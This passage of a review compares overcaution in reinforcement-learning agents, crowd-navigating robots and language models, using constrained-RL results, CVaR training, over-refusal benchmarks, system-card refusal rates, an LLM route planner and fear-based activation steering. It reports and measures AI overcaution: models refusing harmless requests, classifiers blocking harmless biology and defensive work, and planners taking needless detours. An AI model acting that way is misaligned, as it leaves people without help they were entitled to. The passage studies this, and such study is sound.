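The designer could instead penalize only the cost above the limit. The careful route would then incur no penalty, so even a very large λ would not make staying look better. But large penalties can amplify errors in the agent's estimates of how to improve its policy, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO*. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say that a penalty that starts abruptly at the limit makes learning unstable there. They prefer a small bonus for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it.

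Such a bonus can also keep an agent from doing its task. Hazra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus for keeping away from the water is too large, the robot never gets to the rock. The same would happen to the delivery robot if its bonus grew with every unit of cost it avoided, because it would avoid the most cost by staying at the station.

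Their method, IP3O, makes the bonus level off, so being far below the limit earns hardly more than being moderately below it. This helps only if the maximum bonus is small compared with the reward for the task. The careful route uses up the whole limit and earns no bonus, so the delivery robot would still stay at the station if staying earned a bonus above 10. In tests with simulated running robots and a cost limit of 25, Hazra and colleagues varied a setting that controls the bonus's size. At 0.1, the robots earned more reward but often broke the limit. At 0.5, they kept to it much better and still earned a reasonable reward. Higher settings added little safety.

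### When the penalty lags behind

The usual solution is to let the penalty adjust itself. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ, known as the multiplier, according to the rule

new λ = λ + η(J_c(π) − d), or zero if that is negative.

The multiplier λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a rate controlled by the step size η. In principle, λ settles at a value that makes the best permitted policy attractive.

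Belouadah and colleagues explain that, in practice, the multiplier λ responds late. The agent behaves recklessly while λ is small, and by the time λ has grown, it may be large enough to make the agent too cautious.

In the delivery robot example, this can go on indefinitely. Suppose λ starts at zero, rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost above the limit, and falls by 0.01 for each unit below it. Suppose the policy also adapts slowly, so the robot does what would have been best for the value of λ two rounds earlier. It takes the fast route for three rounds, and λ climbs to 1.2. It takes the careful route once, then stays at the station for six rounds while λ falls back to zero. It takes the careful route for two more rounds, then returns to the fast route, and the cycle repeats.

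Over each cycle of 12 rounds, the robot's harm averages exactly 20 per round, so it appears to meet its limit. But it earns 6.5 per round instead of 10, and in three rounds it does three times the permitted amount of harm. Staying at the station half the time is a failure of training, because the careful route was available throughout.

CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues' method, keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The correction grows with the size of the violation, but it is weaker where a small change in the policy would greatly change the cost, so that the agent doesn't become too cautious. The correction pushes the agent toward doing less only until the agent is back within the limit.

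The researchers compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows four of the tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah are robots that should run forward without going too fast, while CarGoal and PointGoal require steering around hazards to reach a goal. PPO-Lagrangian uses the ordinary multiplier, and CPPO-PID adjusts the multiplier with a controller meant to reduce the swings. Each entry gives the return, with the cost in brackets.

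| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

In CarGoal, CPPO-PID earned less than a quarter of the reward that CSPO did, at almost the same cost. The cost limit therefore allowed a much better policy than the one CPPO-PID found. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CSPO but exceeded the limit.

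An agent can get low reward without being too cautious. In Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian got about a third as much reward as CSPO, with three times the safety cost. Its result also varied widely, with a 95 percent interval of about ±475 points, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed.

CSPO also missed good policies. In HalfCheetah, another method, C-TRPO, earned more reward (2,749) at about the same safety cost (15.3). Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their correction depends on accurate estimates of how the policy affects cost, which are hard to get when harm is rare or sudden.

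### Training on the worst outcomes

A limit on average cost can still allow rare disasters. Designers who worry about these may train an agent to maximize its conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is its average return over the worst fraction of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = the average of R, given that R ≤ q_α.

Here R is the return from one episode (one attempt at the task), and q_α is the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. With α at 0.05, the agent tries to improve its average return over the worst 5 percent of episodes.

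Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this can prevent learning in a small test world called the Guarded Maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path to the target passes a guard post, and a longer path avoids it. A guard is at the post in 20 percent of episodes and takes points from the agent if it passes. The loss averages 32 points but varies widely (it follows an exponential distribution).

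The guard takes 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per trip on average, so the short path has the higher average return if it saves more than about six steps. On the worst 5 percent of trips, however, the guard takes about 76 points on average. Since a guard appears on 20 percent of trips, these are the quarter of trips with a guard that have the largest losses. For an exponential distribution with an average of 32, the largest quarter of losses are all above 32 × ln 4, or about 44 points, and their average is 32 points higher than that.

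| Behaviour | Average return over the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Short path | below −60 |
| Never reaching the target | −32 |
| Long path, if the agent arrives | −16 or better |

By this measure, wandering until time runs out is better than taking the short path. An agent that never reaches the target is therefore making a mistake only because the long path is open. If a wall blocked that path, the agent would be doing what its designers had asked for.

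Standard CVaR training discarded evidence of a good strategy that the agent had already found by chance, which was to take the long path. The method runs a batch of 400 episodes, keeps the worst 20 and changes the policy to improve them. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these were successes, so none of them was among the worst 20. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

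The 20 episodes it kept usually didn't change the policy either. Each episode influences the policy according to how far its return falls below the cut-off, q_α. In most batches, none of the 20 reached the target or the guard, so each had a return of −32. The cut-off was then also −32, so every difference was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent is very unlikely to escape from this position by luck. Suppose that at least a fraction β of the policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and that β is larger than α. If each batch contains N episodes, the chance of escaping the deadlock within the next n training steps is at most

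n·exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With n = 10⁶, N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32. The bound is 10⁶ × e⁻³² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 80 million over a million training steps. A batch of 400 would contain at least 100 of the identical bad episodes on average, and that number would have to fall to about 20 before anything better could influence the policy. Such a drop is even less likely with larger batches.

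The bound is informative only when β is well above α. When β is 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. It also requires the worst returns to be exactly equal, which is common when failure has a fixed score but less common when every episode varies slightly.

### Starting neutral, then tightening

As a remedy, Greenberg and colleagues propose starting with α at 1, so that the agent learns from all its episodes, and lowering it steadily to its target over the first 80 percent of training. Successful episodes can then shape the policy early on, before training narrows to the worst ones.

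This wasn't enough in the Guarded Maze. An agent trained on all episodes learned to take the short path, which is best on average, and kept taking it after α had fallen. The researchers therefore added a second component that creates more episodes with difficult conditions, here more frequent guards and higher payments. The agent then saw successes on the long path and frequent losses on the short one. It learned to take the long path with both components, but not with either one alone.

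The combined method, CeSoR, also did well in two other tests. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, and the researchers judged it by its worst 1 percent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the losses in those episodes by 28 percent compared with the other agents. The agent with standard CVaR training was too cautious. It kept too far back and did worse than an ordinary agent even in its worst episodes. In the third test, agents decided how many computer servers to run. The agent with standard CVaR training always ran eight, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand rose suddenly.

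CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, avoid this requirement. CVaR is the average of all the percentiles of return up to α, and an agent can learn these percentiles step by step from every episode. Their method adds this learning to standard CVaR training, so the agent no longer ignores successful episodes and the objective stays the same.

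They tested it in a similar maze with α at 0.1. The agent loses a point per step for up to 100 steps and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and the shortest path crosses a square with a highly unpredictable reward. Standard CVaR training again failed to learn a reasonable policy. The unpredictable reward has a standard deviation of 30, so the worst tenth of its values averages about −54. Even with that loss, the risky path would score better than the −100 for never reaching the goal, unless it took more than about 57 steps.

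Among other recent methods, predictive CVaR made early progress and then failed. Return capping, which ignores any return above a certain level, learned to reach the goal but didn't always choose the safe path. It also required knowing in advance how well the best cautious policy would do. The new method quickly learned the safe path and kept to it. In a second task, where a spacecraft could land on safe ground to the left or gamble on landing to the right, only the new method came close to landing on the left every time.

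With standard CVaR training, the agent did slowly learn to be cautious in a third task, balancing a pendulum. It earns a reward for every moment it keeps the pendulum up, so failing later gives a higher return than failing sooner, and the agent can learn from the difference. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of the comparison because it needs control over the environment, so it's unclear which of the two methods is better where both can be used.

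### Why robots freeze in crowds

A robot can be too cautious because of how it plans, even if nothing is wrong with its learning. In the freezing robot problem, a planner predicts where each person nearby may go and treats that area as dangerous. Predictions become less certain further into the future, so the danger zones grow. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes how these zones can together block every path. The robot then stops or makes useless movements, such as swinging between two directions.

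If people stand at random with a density of ρ per square metre, and each has a circular danger zone of radius r, the share of the floor outside every zone is roughly exp(−πr²ρ), which falls exponentially as the crowd gets denser.

| People per square metre | Free floor, zones of 0.5 m | Free floor, zones of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 8% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 16% | almost none |

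A half-metre zone is roughly the space a person and a small robot need to avoid touching. A 2-metre zone also allows for uncertainty about where the person will be. More accurate prediction shrinks the zones, which frees most of the floor in a sparse crowd. In a dense crowd, even perfect prediction leaves little free floor, and the free patches may not connect.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) tested a robot planner whose predictions were essentially perfect. Simulated people walked in straight lines or circles. The planner knew their positions and predicted their movements with the same formulas the simulation used to move them. Each person had a danger zone that stretched further ahead than behind. The robot had 20 seconds to travel 14 metres, and there were 100 trials at each level of crowding.

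| People | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Collided | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 14.4 m |
| 4 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 16.9 m |
| 7 | 41% | 59% | 0% | 18.8 m |

A simpler planner that treated people as stationary never ran out of time, but it collided in 22, 71 and 82 percent of trials. Predicting how people would move made the robot much safer but did not keep it moving efficiently. The longer paths suggest that many robots that ran out of time were making detours rather than standing still. Real robots' performance also drops well before they freeze, as in the experiments cited in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*.

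The size of the penalty may have caused some of this caution. Mundane gave danger zones the same weight at every level of crowding and added up the danger from each person, so the total penalty could grow with the crowd while the reward for reaching the goal stayed the same. Testing smaller weights and longer time limits would show how often a safe route was available.

Prediction alone also can't solve the problem, because people respond to the robot. Someone walking through a busy station relies on others to step aside slightly. A planner that predicts each person's path as if the robot were absent can't find a route that opens only when people make room. Trautman concludes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot needs a model of cooperation to move safely and efficiently among many people. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues report 488 runs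 in real crowds, which they used to study whether cooperation improves navigation.

A planner that models cooperation can still be too rigid. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* describes a robot and a pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. If the robot predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, it makes an unnecessary detour. If it models the pedestrian as able to react but with a fixed willingness to give way, it predicts that they will slow down and then rush through the gap, and it plans to rush as well. When the planner lets both adjust how much space they are willing to give as they get closer, it finds a smooth path for each. This is a single simulated example, but it shows how a planner can miss a useful path that exists. The robot would be right to wait if the pedestrian would not move over.

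In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal compared a learned policy with ORCA, a planner that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. They put between 11 and 21 simulated pedestrians in an area 3 metres square and measured how often the robot reached its goal without a collision. ORCA was given everyone's true position and velocity, but its success rate fell from 95.2 to 74.8 percent as the crowd grew, and it froze more often. With the learned policy, the success rate fell from 96.2 to 86.4 percent, and the robot was nearly stationary less than 1 percent of the time.

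The learned policy had trained with no more than 16 pedestrians. Its training reward included a penalty for being close to people, which weakened as more people surrounded the robot. When the penalty did not weaken this way, success with 21 pedestrians was 80.4 percent. Changing how the robot represented the crowd had a far larger effect. The policy received information about a fixed number of the nearest people, and success fell to 2 percent when the researchers removed that cap. Zhang and colleagues also warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, but their experiment doesn't test this because every version used the same collision penalty.

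A robot can even stop when it has a good path, if it keeps putting off taking it. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that replans at every moment and each time rates waiting slightly better than moving. Suppose the robot loses 0.01 points by waiting for a tenth of a second and 0.02 by setting off, because of a small risk. If it compares only these two numbers, it waits every time. After five minutes it has lost 30 points to avoid a loss of 0.02. The planner fails because it never adds up the points it loses by waiting, not because the risk or the penalty is too large.

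### Pessimism about untried actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, such as logs of past deliveries, and can't try an action to check whether it is as good as it seems. If the agent simply picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will often pick one that the records barely cover and whose value it has greatly overestimated. Designers therefore make these agents pessimistic, for example by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

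Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 10,000 trips by route A, which earned 5 points on average, and four trips by route B, which earned 9 on average. One simple pessimistic method subtracts 10/√n from each average, where n is the number of trips. Route A then scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 and route B scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the robot takes route A. If the log had contained six trips by route B with the same average, route B would have scored 4.92 and the robot would have taken it.

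Whether the robot is too cautious depends on facts that aren't in the log. If the four good trips were lucky and route B occasionally destroys the robot, pessimism protects it from a serious mistake. But if route B is worth 9 points, the robot gives up 4 points on every trip. Like a fox that has stopped digging, it gets no evidence that would correct it. If its designers later retrain it on its own deliveries, the new log will contain only trips by route A.

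## Do language models show the same overcaution?

A language model can refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This is called over-refusal. Someone who asks "how do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but the word "kill" also appears in requests for help with violence. Developers train models to refuse those requests, and the refusals can spread to questions about software. In signal detection theory, refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and giving harmful help is a miss.

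Language models can be overcautious about physical dangers too, for example when they plan a robot's route. But in other tasks they overlook most of the dangers.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Paul Röttger and his colleagues released XSTest, an early test for over-refusal, in 2023. It contains 250 safe requests of ten types, including ones that use violent words in a harmless sense. It also has 200 unsafe requests that resemble the safe ones, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, refused more than a third of the safe requests outright.

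OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 requests. Justin Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still looked risky. Other models then filtered out any that were still harmful. Among the models tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

### Do models that refuse more do less harm?

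*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. Other language models classified each response as a refusal, a harmless answer or a harmful answer. The table shows results for five of the 21 models on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
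| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Some of these models differ in their threshold for refusing, and others in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model is counted as detecting the danger whenever it avoids giving a harmful answer to a harmful request, d′ is about 5.4 for Qwen, 4.0 for Llama, 3.3 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Airavata. Llama and DeepSeek distinguish the two kinds of request about equally well, but Llama refuses on much weaker evidence of harm. Airavata makes many errors of both kinds because it distinguishes them poorly. These values are approximate, since a model can give a harmless answer without recognizing that the request was harmful.

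Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. But developers may still face a trade-off within a single model. Differences in threshold move the two error rates in opposite directions, and differences in discrimination move them in the same direction, so the effects can cancel out across a mixed group of models.

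The refusal rates are also more reliable than the rates of harmful answers. The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely about refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

Particular words or topics seem to trigger many of the false alarms. Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, it said it would not respond in a way that might seem discriminatory. On a set of statements about social groups, the related Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6 percent. Words for some groups often appear in hateful text, so a model may learn to treat the words themselves as a warning.

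### Error rates in newer commercial models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports much lower refusal rates. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It tested each model with and without the claude.ai system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety advice.

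| Model | Harmful answers, model alone | Needless refusals, model alone | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made every model give fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals, which is the effect a lower threshold for refusing would have. For Fable 5.1, the rate of harmful answers fell by 4.86 percentage points and the rate of needless refusals rose by 0.34 percentage points.

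Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects is harmful, then over a million such requests the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and add about 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. As with the impala, the prompt is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 70 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

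These tests left out the classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and can block the model's response. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and when they did, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

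The rate was far higher in some specialized tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Another group of testers reported that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

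Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in that area and could do more harm if misused. This follows the smoke detector principle. Anthropic also improved the classifiers, which blocked defensive programming much less often than Fable 5's but still more often than Opus 5's.

*RefusalBench* (2026) found even larger differences between developers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology requests in 91.7 percent of 60 trials, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1 percent of a larger set that also included borderline requests. The 60 trials used only 12 different requests, so another selection could easily change the exact figure. Framing the larger set differently raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6 percent to 86.7 percent.

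### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

A model that can only comply or refuse has to treat a doubtful request as either safe or dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which judges the model's answer instead of the request. The method multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. If both run from 0 to 1, a fully helpful but dangerous answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a flat refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

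OpenAI reported that this training reduced both kinds of error, in released models and controlled experiments. Models became substantially more helpful and safer, especially on requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Their remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still lists safe completions among its main safety tests, including tests with users under 18 and with agents.

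Partial answers make false alarms less harmful, because a person with a harmless request still gets some help. But they can also produce a new kind of miss. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a harmful request and then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict and flagged many answers like this, even though the answers often discouraged drug use.

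*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct method. On harmless requests, the model's reward is the average of two scores. One measures how helpful the answer is. The other comes from a language model that rates refusal on a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that blocks even safe related requests. Like safe completions, this method treats refusal as a matter of degree.

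### The robot and the dry floor

Besides refusing harmless requests, language models can also avoid harmless places. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) used language models to guide a simulated robot through a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital. The robot's instructions could be as vague as "move carefully". There were one to three situations along its way, such as a wet floor, a queue or a worker on a ladder.

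In the CoRS planner, one model describes what cameras see in each place. A second model uses the descriptions to decide whether each situation is worth a detour and which of two situations is worse. An ordinary search program then finds a route. The researchers chose the right route for each of 1,350 problems in advance. In 450 of them, any detour was needless. Other problems included something the robot must never cross, such as an infant on the floor.

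| Planner | Needless detours | Crossed a forbidden place |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest path | 0% | 72% |
| Avoids every situation equally | 67% | 25% |
| Scores each situation separately | 52% | 11% |
| CoRS | 38% | 2% |

Avoiding everything equally was not even the safest policy. When every route crosses something the robot is meant to avoid, a planner that treats all these situations alike can't steer it away from the worst one.

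CoRS normally used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second model. With the more powerful Claude Opus 5 in its place, the planner's judgments about which of two situations was worse matched the researchers' 89.6 percent of the time instead of 75.5. But the planner also avoided 91 percent of the situations instead of 82, and needless detours rose from 38.2 to 42.5 percent. In one problem, a cleaning sign stood on a dry floor. Opus 5 assumed the description had missed a film of water too thin to see and chose a route twice as long.

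More capable models aren't always more cautious, since Claude Sonnet 5 made needless detours in only 17.6 percent of cases. The larger problem was that the descriptions left out evidence of safety. They included shoppers and cleaning signs but omitted the gaps between the shoppers and the dry tiles under the signs. When Endo and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the texts they had used to create the scenes, needless detours fell to 5.6 percent. Those texts may have been unusually useful, because the same researchers had decided which routes were right. The planner's design also made it more cautious, since it avoids any place the second model can't judge from the description.

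### Does fear help a model detect danger?

Models that judge photographs often miss hazards. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, cites a study in which an older model, Claude 3 Opus, found only 29 percent of hazards on construction sites. Zhou tested whether something like fear could correct this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that works with pictures and text. The model assessed 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of which were unsafe.

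A neural network represents a picture as long lists of numbers. Zhou took photographs that people had labelled as frightening or neutral, removed those showing damaged buildings or disasters, and recorded these numbers while the model processed the rest. The difference between the average for frightening photographs and the average for neutral ones gave a "fear direction". Zhou then added half of this difference to the model's internal numbers while it assessed the buildings, a technique called activation steering.

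| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 |
| Random change of the same size | 12 | 2 | 0.92 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 |

Adding the fear direction made the model call more buildings unsafe, but it didn't make the model better at identifying the unsafe ones. Subtracting it made the model flag no buildings. A direction for happiness made almost no difference. Zhou found no usable direction for sadness to compare, so the effect may come from negative emotion in general rather than fear specifically.

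It is less certain that fear made discrimination worse. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, which would make d′ infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction to estimate it. If the model's true false alarm rate were 5 percent, it would still have about a 1 in 4 chance of raising none among 28 buildings. Its d′ would then be about 1.03, the same as with fear.

Fear also gave better results than lowering the threshold on the model's own probabilities until it flagged the same number of buildings. With fear, the model found three more unsafe buildings and raised three fewer false alarms, but the test was so small that this is weak evidence.

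The steered model wasn't necessarily overcautious. It missed 18 fewer unsafe buildings and raised 10 more false alarms, which is an improvement unless a false alarm does nearly twice as much harm as a miss. But more than half of these buildings were unsafe. If only 5 percent were, the same change in error rates would be an improvement only if a miss did at least 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

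Most of the effect arose when the model described the photographs. Steering only that stage produced 94 percent of the increase in unsafe buildings found, while steering only the later decision, with the descriptions fixed, produced 6 percent. The descriptions became more severe on average whether Zhou added or subtracted the fear direction, but the final decisions moved in opposite directions, so more severe descriptions alone don't explain the effect.

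### How close is the comparison with fear?

Over-refusal and animal fear both involve a response to things that resemble a danger, a threshold for that response, and a reason to prefer one kind of error. The two are most alike when a word such as "kill" triggers a refusal regardless of what the person wants. But existing tests don't show whether refusals generalize in the same way as fear. XSTest compares safe requests with unsafe ones, whereas measuring a generalization gradient requires a series of steps in between, like the rings in the panic disorder experiments. Researchers could write requests that change gradually from harmful to harmless and measure how quickly refusals decline.

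They could also ask the model separately whether each request is harmful, to see whether it refuses requests that it recognizes as harmless.

Aversions in language models come from training, and avoidance doesn't sustain them as it does phobias. A language model usually doesn't learn from individual conversations, so answering a harmless request wouldn't correct its aversion. Its developers have to correct it, and they can often see the needless refusals or hear about them from users. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards within two months of its launch. But developers can't easily tell how much harm a refusal prevented, because they don't know what the person would have done with the answer.

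A refusal also need not involve anything like fear. Zhou's experiment shows that a representation of frightening scenes can change how readily a model reports danger, but not that models use this representation when they refuse requests. Researchers could test this by subtracting the fear direction while a model answers XSTest. If the model then refused fewer of the safe requests, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the fear representation contributes to unnecessary refusals.

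## How can an aversion be loosened without losing its protection?

Developers can loosen a language model's refusals once they see that too many are needless. An animal or agent that learns on its own has a harder problem, because its caution can keep it from finding out what is safe. It may be badly hurt if it gives up its fear too early, but if it never does, it loses whatever lies beyond the feared place. Mahajan and colleagues used a simulated maze to show how a constant fear bias can keep an agent from finding a larger reward. They propose that fear should have less influence as the world becomes more predictable.

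### Fear that fades as outcomes become predictable

The agent in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* has two learning systems. The instrumental system is an ordinary Q-learner, which learns the value Q of each action a in each state s from rewards and pain together. After every step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here pain counts as negative reward, and α is a learning rate. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, δ, which is large when things turn out much better or worse than the agent expected.

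The fear system learns only from pain. If p is the pain at the current step, or 0 if there is none, the system updates P(s), the pain it expects from state s onward:

P(s) ← P(s) + α[p + γP(s′) − P(s)].

This rule doesn't include rewards, so even a very large reward can't cancel the memory of pain felt on the way to it. Painless visits can cancel that memory because each one lowers P(s).

The agent then gives each action a score that combines the two systems:

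score(a) = (1 − ω)A(s, a) + ωP(s)w(a).

A(s, a) is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the state. w(a) is 1 for actions that withdraw from danger and 0 for all others. The agent chooses partly at random but favours actions with higher scores. The weight ω sets the influence of fear, from 0 for an ordinary learner to 1 for an agent guided only by fear.

When ω is 0.5, the agent favours going on only if that looks better than withdrawing by more than the pain it expects. The margin must exceed a ninth of the expected pain when ω is 0.1, and nine times the expected pain when ω is 0.9. The instrumental values already include pain, so the fear system counts it a second time.

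To make the weight flexible, Mahajan and colleagues keep a running average, u, of the size of recent prediction errors:

u ← u + η(|δ| − u), with ω = κu, up to a maximum of 1.

The learning rate η determines how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into a weight. When the agent's experiences keep surprising it, u is high and fear has a strong influence. As its predictions improve, u falls and the instrumental system takes over. The opposite order, in which an agent is trained to be risk-neutral first and more risk-averse later, suits a simulator, where early failures do no real harm.

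### Results in simulated worlds

The researchers first tested the agent in a grid, where it started in one corner. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner earned 1 point, and painful squares in between subtracted 0.1. A move went in the intended direction 90 percent of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. Each agent played 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

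Of the three fixed weights tested, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 0.5 was the safest, but it made the agent slower than 0.1 did. The agent with a weight of 0.9 did badly on both safety and speed. If it expected 0.1 points of pain, it went on only when that looked 0.9 points better than withdrawing, and the goal itself was worth only 1 point. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so a hesitating agent kept taking steps and sometimes slipped onto painful squares.

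The agent with flexible fear was almost as safe as the one with a weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its weight started high and settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because the sideways slips kept producing some surprise.

This result is promising but limited. The flexible weight ended up close to 0.5, and a fixed weight of about 0.4 might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one in this comparison. They also searched for good values of κ and η in each simulated world. They acknowledge that the simulations show only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and efficiency, not that all do.

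Better evidence for flexibility comes from a test in which the researchers moved the goal to another corner halfway through training. The agent with flexible fear found it efficiently, while the agent whose fear had a fixed weight of 0.5 adapted more slowly and learned less about the value of the squares around the new goal.

Strong constant fear also caused problems in a world with three routes to the same goal, each with a different amount of pain. Raising the fixed weight to 0.7 reduced the agent's total pain, but above 0.7 the agent could suffer more pain and take more steps. It spent more of its time on the longest route, which was painless, and the value it learned for the goal spread less clearly to the squares along the way.

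In another simulation, meant to resemble chronic pain, the agent started in a painful place and could move or stay still. With constant fear, it often stayed in pain, although moving would have taken it to the goal. The flexible agent overcame its fear and left. Mahajan and colleagues compare the agent that stayed to people whose fear of movement keeps them from discovering that moving would help.

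The researchers suggest that some anxiety and chronic pain may occur because fear keeps too much influence when life becomes predictable, rather than because the fear system is always too strong. If so, therapy might help by teaching people to distinguish what they can control from what they can't. This fits the evidence that learning about control protects rats from helplessness, but the researchers did not test any patients.

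### Do people reduce their fear in the same way?

Mahajan and colleagues looked for flexible fear in people by putting 28 healthy adults in a virtual underwater scene. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and changed to one of four colours. The participant then had to touch it or pull their hand back, and might receive a painful shock.

The correct response was to touch for one colour and to withdraw for another. With these two colours, participants received a shock 20 percent of the time after the correct response and 80 percent of the time after the wrong one. In the first half of the experiment, the other two colours brought a shock half of the time whatever the participant did. In the second half, touching became the correct response to one of them and withdrawing to the other, which made outcomes more controllable and more predictable. Participants received 89 shocks on average,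 compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

If fear fades as uncertainty falls, people should have withdrawn too often at first and less often later. The direct measures did not clearly show this. A bias toward withdrawal in the first half fell just short of statistical significance, and its decline was not significant in either choices or reaction times. The researchers point out that these measures can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random guess.

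They therefore compared four models of how people made their choices. The table shows each model's estimated error in predicting choices it was not fitted to, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Learning from shocks only | 8,202 |
| With a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960 |
| With constant fear as well | 7,948 |
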